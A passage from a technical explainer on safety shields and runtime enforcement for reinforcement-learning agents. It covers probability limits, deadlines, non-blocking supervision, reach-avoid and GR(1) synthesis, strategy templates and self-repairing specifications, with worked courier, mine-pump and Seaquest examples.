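| dry | flooded | 50% | yes |
| flooded | flooded | 100% | no |

1. A maximally permissive shield must leave the three plans within the limit unchanged.
2. Suppose the lift stops at floor 1 and the courier proposes the flooded route. The courier may be following the plan "flooded, dry", so the shield must allow it.
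3. Suppose the lift stops at floor 2 and the courier proposes the flooded route there. The courier may be following "dry, flooded", so the shield must allow this too.
4. A courier that plans to take the flooded route on both floors therefore never meets a refusal, and it always ruins the parcel. The shield is not safe.

The same argument works for a limit of 10% if a flooded route ruins the parcel only 20% of the time. The total risk is then 10% with one flooded route and 20% with two.

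A limit on probability is difficult for the shield to enforce because it concerns all the runs an agent might produce, while the shield observes only one. The limit is like the rule about mean response time over all runs, which no single trace can satisfy or violate. A limit of zero removes the difficulty, because a flooded route on either floor is then enough to exceed it. The shield can therefore block that route whatever the courier would have done on the other floor.

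Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows only safe policies and, under certain conditions, every safe policy. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' result because the two shields receive different information from the agent. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' design, the agent starts with a budget of acceptable risk and must decide, with each action, how much of it to assign to each state that might follow. Before the lift moves, the courier has to assign a budget to each floor, and the average can't exceed 50%. It can assign 100% to one floor and nothing to the other, but not 100% to both. Every safe plan fits some assignment. In Heck and colleagues' proof, the shield doesn't receive a budget for the floor that the courier does not visit.

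If the agent makes no declaration, the designer has to give something up. Heck and colleagues define several shields that do this in different ways:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not occur. It allows the flooded route on both floors, so it never interferes with a safe plan, but it can exceed the limit.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those situations. It is safe, but it refuses the flooded route on both floors.
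- A *saturated* shield is safe and cannot allow any further plan without becoming unsafe. For the courier, one such shield allows the flooded route only on floor 1, and another allows it only on floor 2.

They also give a method for building a permissive shield while the agent runs. It starts with the classical shield, records the choices that shield refuses, and allows each one if the result is still safe. It must make these changes between runs. Otherwise, it would allow the flooded route on whichever floor the lift stopped, and the parcel would be lost.

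Heck and colleagues compared these shields in a small corridor with slippery cells, a power-management task and two drone-delivery tasks. The table gives results, with a limit of 20%, for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry is the probability that the agent reaches a bad state, followed in brackets by the share of its actions that the shield allowed. The per-action shield here allows an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a fixed amount.

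| Task | No shield | Classical shield | Per-action shield | Shield built while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 12.5% (74%) | 12.5% (94%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 6.2% (87%) |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Drone delivery, larger | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) |

With the per-action shield, the agent exceeded the limit in two of the four tasks, where the shield allowed every action. With the shield built while running, the agent stayed within the limit in all four tasks, and this shield allowed more actions than the classical shield. In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit even without a shield, yet the classical shield refused 98% of its actions.

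The share of actions a shield allows measures how often it interferes, not how often the drone delivers. For example, a shield could allow every action of a drone that just hovers over its starting point.

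## What has to be added before progress can be guaranteed?

The proof about stop-only enforcers has four premises: the enforcer knows only the actions so far, decides on each action at once, leaves valid runs unchanged, and faces a system that may continue in any way. To guarantee that a hovering drone makes its delivery, a designer has to drop at least one of them. Buffering monitors drop the second, because they can hold actions back before deciding on them. Dropping one of the others allows stronger guarantees than buffering does, but the designer then has to supply a model of the environment, override some of the agent's choices, or assume something that no monitor can check.

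### Adding a deadline

"Deliver within ten steps" is a safety property, but an enforcer that can only halt the courier cannot guarantee it, just as it cannot guarantee Schneider's limit in seconds. An enforcer that can also steer the courier and has a map of the building can guarantee some of these deadlines.

Suppose the courier stands three dry cells from the recipient's door. It needs four steps, three to reach the door and one to deliver. If k steps remain before the deadline and the courier needs n more, it can succeed exactly when k ≥ n. The difference k − n is its slack, which starts at 10 − 4 = 6. A move towards the door leaves the slack unchanged, a wait reduces it by one, and a move away reduces it by two. The shield allows every action that keeps the slack at zero or above. The courier may therefore wait six times, at any points on the way, after which the shield has to choose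 every remaining step.

An obstacle, such as a trolley rolling into the corridor, uses up some of this slack. The shield has to reserve enough steps for the worst case its model allows.

| What the obstacle can do | Steps the shield reserves | Waits it can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 |
| Make up to 3 moves fail | 7 | 3 |
| Make up to 7 moves fail | 11 | the shield cannot enforce a deadline of 10 |
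| Block the corridor for ever | no finite number is enough | the shield cannot enforce any deadline |

This shield is transparent for the deadline property when there is no obstacle, since a run that delivers in time never has negative slack. If an obstacle may appear, the shield can block runs that would have met the deadline. Suppose the courier wants to wait four times and the trolley never comes. The courier would have delivered on the eighth step, but the shield prevents the fourth wait because the trolley might still have blocked three moves.

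The deadline also excludes runs that satisfied the original requirement. Even a deadline of a thousand steps, which would allow 996 waits, excludes a delivery on step 1,001. The original requirement was only that delivery happen eventually, so it gives the designer no basis for choosing a particular deadline.

### Keeping the goal within reach

Control engineers have long used a weaker requirement, that the system never reach a state from which it cannot finish. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, describes systems that change state when events occur, such as a machine breaking down or a customer joining a queue. The designer marks some states as the end of a completed task. A system is *non-blocking* if every finite run it can produce has a continuation that ends in a marked state. In symbols, if L is the set of finite runs and Lₘ is the set of those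 that end in a marked state, then L is the set of all prefixes of runs in Lₘ.

One example is a machine with the states Idle, Working and Down. Starting a job takes it from Idle to Working. Finishing the job takes it back to Idle, a breakdown takes it from Working to Down, and a repair takes it from Down to Idle. Only Idle is marked. The machine is non-blocking because it can return to Idle from either of the other states.

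A *supervisor* is a controller that makes a system non-blocking by preventing some of its events. For the courier, it would keep the robot out of the storeroom, whose door locks behind it. Given a model of the building, "never enter a state from which delivery is impossible" is a safety property, because every violation happens at a definite step. An enforcer that can prevent individual moves can therefore guarantee it. This stops the courier from locking itself in, a failure that a shield for the hazard clause permits.

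Non-blocking does not rule out the courier that waits in cell 2, because a delivery remains possible after every wait. It also doesn't specify who brings about the finish. The broken machine can return to Idle only if somebody repairs it, but the definition requires only that a repair be possible.

The supervisor needs a model that covers every combination of the processes' states. Ramadge and Wonham describe two users of a shared resource, each of whom is idle, requesting it or using it, giving nine combined states. Ten such users have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Solving the basic control problems takes time polynomial in the number of combined states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of processes.

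### Chance and fairness

The proof about stop-only enforcers treats every continuation as possible, including the one in which the courier waits forever. If the courier chooses its actions at random, that continuation may have probability zero.

Suppose the courier is in cell 3 and, whatever has happened before, chooses "deliver" with probability at least 0.05 at each step. The probability that it has not delivered after 100 steps is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and this bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The courier therefore delivers *almost surely*, that is, with probability one. This is weaker than delivering *surely*, in every possible run, because the run w w w …, in which it never delivers, is still possible.

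The argument extends to goals that are several steps away if the system is non-blocking. Suppose a supervisor keeps the courier out of the storeroom and off the ramp, so it is always in cell 1, 2 or 3. From any of these cells, some sequence of at most three actions leads to a delivery. If the courier takes every allowed action with probability at least 0.05, it delivers within any three steps with probability at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The probability that it has failed after 3m steps is then at most

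(1 − 1/8,000)ᵐ

which also approaches zero. The bound is pessimistic, and it falls below 1% only after about 110,000 steps. An almost-sure guarantee can therefore be of little practical use when someone is waiting for the parcel.

Theorists often replace the probabilities with a *fairness* assumption, such as that the system takes an action infinitely often if the action is available infinitely often. This gives the same conclusion without numbers. But fairness is itself a liveness property, so a monitor cannot detect a violation from a finite record.

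A trained policy can easily break the assumption. The table shows how the result for cell 3 depends on the probability of the needed action.

| Probability of "deliver" at each step | Chance of no delivery in 100 steps | Steps until a delivery is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36.6% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 693 |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | about 693,000 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

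If waiting seems to earn the most reward, the probability of delivering may become tiny during training. It becomes exactly zero if the designer then deploys a version that always takes the highest-rated action. A courier that explored widely and delivered often during training may therefore never deliver once deployed.

It is also not enough for the probability to be positive at every step. Suppose the probability of delivering at step t is 1/(t + 1)², so it falls from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on. The probability of never delivering is then

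(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

A fixed lower bound rules this out.

### Controllers that hold a plan

A designer can compute a strategy for reaching the goal instead of relying on the agent to get there eventually. In a *reach-avoid game*, the system has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden state first, whatever the environment does. The courier's P is a reach-avoid objective.

Where the procedure for a safety game deletes states, the one for reaching a goal starts with the goal and adds them:

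A₀ = the goal states, and Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {g : some action a has Post(g, a) ⊆ Aᵢ}

As before, Post(g, a) is the set of states that may follow state g after action a. In the courier's building, the goal is any state in which the courier has delivered the parcel.

| Stage | State added | Action that makes progress |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (3, Carrying) | deliver |
| A₂ | (2, Carrying) | right |
| A₃ | (1, Carrying) | right |
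| Later | none | |

The resulting set is the *attractor* of the goal. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) defines it as the states from which a player can force at least one visit to the goal in finitely many steps. The storeroom is never added to the set, because waiting there gets the robot no closer to the goal, and neither is the ramp, because the robot may slip.

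The controller chooses its actions using the stage at which each state entered the set. In a state that entered at stage i, the controller takes an action that leads to an earlier stage, so it delivers within i steps. Liveness proofs use this stage number as their measure of remaining work.

Some systems have to reach their goal repeatedly. In a *Büchi game*, the system must visit goal states infinitely often. To solve it, we compute the attractor of the goal states, discard the goal states from which the system cannot force a return to a goal, and repeat until nothing changes. Suppose a courier's only recipient lives behind a door that locks after the first delivery, trapping the courier inside with no more parcels. The courier could win the reach-avoid game by delivering once, but could not win the Büchi game "always eventually deliver".

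Both games treat the environment as an opponent. If the model allows a lift to stay out of order for ever, a courier that needs the lift has no winning strategy, however unlikely this is. The designer then has to state what the environment will do. *GR(1)* specifications, short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, have a standard form for such promises:

(θᵉ ∧ □ρᵉ ∧ □◇J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ □ρˢ ∧ □◇J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₙˢ)

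The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side contains the guarantees of the system (s). Each side has a starting condition (θ), a rule for every step (ρ), and a list of things that must happen infinitely often (the J's). For the courier, the assumption might be that the lift works infinitely often, and the guarantee that the courier delivers infinitely often.

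A specification is *realizable* if the system has a strategy that meets its guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the specification's assumptions. A synthesis tool can check this and construct the controller in time polynomial in the size of the game between system and environment, whereas synthesis from arbitrary LTL formulas can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The controller can make progress without a learning agent by pursuing its goals in rotation. But if an assumption is false, the specification guarantees nothing.

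### Why no largest set of allowed actions exists

A synthesised controller follows one plan, while a shield is meant to leave the agent as much choice as possible. For safety rules, a single set of allowed actions in each state achieves this. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) show in *Permissive strategies* that for other objectives there may be no winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all other winning strategies.

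An example with one state and two actions shows why. "Wait" leaves the courier where it is, and "go" takes it to its goal.

1. For any number N, the strategy "allow up to N waits, then allow only go" guarantees that the courier reaches its goal.
2. The strategy with N + 1 waits also guarantees it, and allows strictly more.
3. A strategy that included all of these would have to allow a wait after any number of waits. It would then allow the run in which the courier waits for ever.

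Every strategy that guarantees success must therefore forbid waiting at some point, even though it could have allowed one more step of waiting and still succeeded. This applies to any shield for the reachability objective.

Bernet and colleagues prove that this happens in every game that is not essentially a safety game. Take a game in which the system can stay in its winning region forever and still lose, and let σ be such a losing run. For every finite prefix of σ, some winning strategy follows that prefix before pursuing the goal. A strategy that included all of these strategies would allow every prefix of σ, and therefore the losing run σ itself. The argument resembles the proof about stop-only enforcers, in which a run without a bad prefix passes one permitted step at a time.

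Their alternative is a strategy that includes every memoryless winning strategy, meaning every winning strategy whose moves depend only on the current state. They find one by turning the game into a safety game with counters. Each counter records how often the run has passed through one kind of unfavourable state without reaching a better one, and a count above a fixed limit is a violation. The limit is the number of states of that kind, because a memoryless winning strategy never returns to one of them before reaching a better state. This limit is a deadline computed from the size of the game. In the wait-and-go example, the only memoryless winning strategy is "always go", so the shield need not allow even one wait.

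### Templates instead of lists

Anand and colleagues represent many winning strategies at once with a *strategy template*, which combines three kinds of local condition:

- the system never takes an *unsafe* action;
- it takes a *co-live* action only finitely often;
- if it is infinitely often in a state where an action from a *live group* is available, it takes an action from that group infinitely often.

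For the wait-and-go courier, the template is the live group {go}. It allows any finite number of waits before the courier goes, and every strategy that satisfies it reaches the goal. This removes the need to choose N. But the template is a liveness condition, so an enforcer cannot impose it by checking each action against a list.

Templates also exclude some winning strategies. Suppose a courier makes endless rounds, each starting in a lobby. It can go directly to the recipient, or take a lift that either brings it to the recipient or returns it to the lobby. If it tries the lift first and takes the direct route whenever the lift fails, it reaches the recipient in every round. But if the lift never fails, the courier visits the lobby infinitely often without ever taking the direct route, which violates the live group that the algorithm computes for this game.

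Templates are useful when requirements or equipment change. If an action becomes unavailable, the courier can often use another from the same live group without a new computation. Templates for several goals can be combined, but they sometimes conflict, for example when one requires an action infinitely often and another allows it only finitely often. This method can therefore miss solutions, but it found the complete winning region in all 1,400 games that Anand and colleagues tested.

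### Raising the probability of progress

With Ritam Raha, the same researchers turned templates into a shield for learned policies, which they describe in *Follow the STARs*. The policy gives each action a probability, and the shield changes the probabilities as the run goes on. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and reduces the probability of a co-live action each time the agent takes it. For a live group, it counts the visits since the agent last took an action from the group, and adds

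γ × (that count)

to the weight of each action in the group. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the pressure grows. A second parameter, the threshold θ, removes any action whose rescaled probability has fallen to θ or below.

Suppose the wait-and-go courier chooses "go" with probability 0.02, and let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01.

| Waits so far | Weight of "go" | Weight of "wait" | Probability of "go" |
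|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 10.9% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 51.0% |
| 100 | 10.02 | 0.98 | 91.1% |
| 970 | 97.02 | 0.98 | 100%, because "wait" has fallen to θ |

The shield reduces the probability that the courier waits ten times in a row from 82% to about 2.4%. The threshold makes it certain, not just almost certain, that the courier eventually goes, because it cannot wait more than 970 times. Even a policy that gave "go" almost no probability would have to go after at most 990 waits. For fixed parameters, the shield thus guarantees progress by imposing a deadline, which the designer sets indirectly through γ and θ.

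With a smaller γ, the shield interferes less. With γ = 0.001, the courier still waits ten times in a row with probability 78%, close to its unshielded behaviour, but the threshold forces it to go only after 97,000 waits. *Follow the STARs* proves that this holds in general. For any chosen length and margin, some parameters keep the probability of every history up to that length from falling by more than the margin, provided the history can still lead to success. An operator can also change γ during a run, for example to send a robot to its charging station urgently when its battery is low.

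If the objective is achievable from every state, a small enough γ also keeps the discounted return as close as we like to that of the original policy. However, the shield may do this by postponing the objective. The courier that prefers a charging pad to a distant delivery would keep almost all of its reward, because the shield would send it to the door so late that discounting makes the lost reward negligible. Its parcel would arrive, but perhaps after thousands of steps.

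The shield changes the odds of runs that would have succeeded anyway, so it is not transparent. Building it requires knowing which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. If the designer treats chance events as an opponent's moves, the shielded agent meets its objective in every run that starts in the winning region. Treating them as random weakens this guarantee to probability one, but may enlarge the winning region.

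### A shield that repairs its own specification

The assumptions in a specification may turn out to be wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield that detects some of these errors and rewrites its specification while the agent runs (*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*).

The shield allows every action that keeps the system in the GR(1) winning region. Georgescu and colleagues prove that from every state the agent visits, the system still has a strategy that achieves its goals, as long as the environment satisfies its stated assumptions. They also state that the shield does not enforce those goals. The guarantee resembles non-blocking supervision but is somewhat stronger, because under those assumptions the system can force success without further cooperation from the environment.

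Their main example is a pump that drains a mine. It has two rules:

- after high water, the pump must run at the next step;
- after methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

The specification assumes that two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water, and that high water and methane never occur together. The agent may also pump when the water is not high, for example while electricity is cheap.

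If high water and methane do occur together, the rules contradict each other and the shield has no allowed action, so a repair is needed.

1. A checker detects that the environment has broken an assumption, and the system pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. Here it drops the assumption that the two conditions exclude each other.
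3. A synthesis tool tests whether the system can still keep its guarantees. It cannot, and the tool produces a strategy with which the environment could force a violation.
4. The learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees. The pumping rule now applies only if there is high water and no methane.
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

Georgescu and colleagues also added the progress requirement that high water must always eventually clear. No controller can guarantee this if methane can stay forever, so the synthesis tool rejected the specification. They had to add the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often.

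Under that assumption, the step-by-step rules ensure progress. If the water is high during two consecutive steps without methane, the repaired pumping rule forces the pump to run twice in a row, which clears the water under the specification's assumptions. Any agent that obeys the rules therefore drains the mine, whatever its goal. The pumping rule is in effect a one-step deadline that applies whenever pumping is safe.

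### Results in the mine and the submarine

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them in one where they could. The table shows the test results. "Success" means obeying both rules in their repaired form, so it does not directly measure the progress requirement. Rewards are negative because they consist of penalties for electricity use, switching the pump and high water.

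| Controller | Mean reward in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The agent with the self-repairing shield obeyed the rules in every test and gave up much less reward than the fixed controller, which also obeyed them. The unshielded agent got more reward by breaking the rules. Two standard methods that train an agent to respect constraints without a shield obeyed the rules throughout training but succeeded in only about 1% of tests. The shielded agents in the table used the same learning algorithm, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the repair.

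The other test used Seaquest, the submarine game from the 2017 shielding experiments. The submarine has to rescue divers and surface for oxygen. The original specification assumed that it uses one unit of oxygen per step under water, but in the test it used two per step once its supply had fallen to 48. The agent with the self-repairing shield never ran out of oxygen, while agents with shields based on the old rate almost always did. The mean reward with the self-repairing shield was 58.8, compared with 224.6 in training. An agent whose shield used the repaired specification from the start averaged 75.6, but with five training runs per method, the difference between these two shields could easily be due to chance.

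The repair kept the safety rule but also removed two of the submarine's rescue goals, because at the faster rate the submarine could no longer reach the divers at those depths without risking its oxygen. Georgescu and colleagues measured success in this game only by the oxygen rule, because a shield cannot enforce the rescue requirement. The submarine could therefore achieve the 100% success rate while rescuing fewer divers than the original specification required.

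### What happens when the assumptions are false

The repair in Seaquest came early enough to save the submarine, partly because of when the change occurred. In the specification, the submarine rises four units per step and the greatest depth is 92, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps. At the faster rate, 23 steps use 46 units of oxygen, so a supply of 48 is just enough. If the rate had doubled when the supply was 40, a submarine at the greatest depth would have run out after 20 steps, still 12 units below the surface. The old shield would have allowed it to be there, because 40 units were plenty at the old rate. No new specification could have saved that submarine, so the program would have had to weaken the oxygen rule itself.

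Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired shield always lets the run continue from its current state, but the repaired specification may require very little. The program looks for the smallest change first, and if no smaller change works, it can end with a guarantee that every run satisfies. The program also pauses the agent while it computes the repair. Georgescu and colleagues warn that this computation can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. The pause is harmless in a simulator, but a real submarine would keep using oxygen while the agent waited.

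The repair also depends on detecting that an assumption is false. A single step with both high water and methane refutes the assumption that they never coincide, but no finite number of steps can refute the assumption that methane will clear infinitely often. If the methane never clears, the pump stays off, the water stays high, and the agent obeys both repaired rules at every step. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the checker could issue a warning after many steps without a methane-free interval, but the warning does not immediately trigger a repair, because the methane might still clear at the next step.
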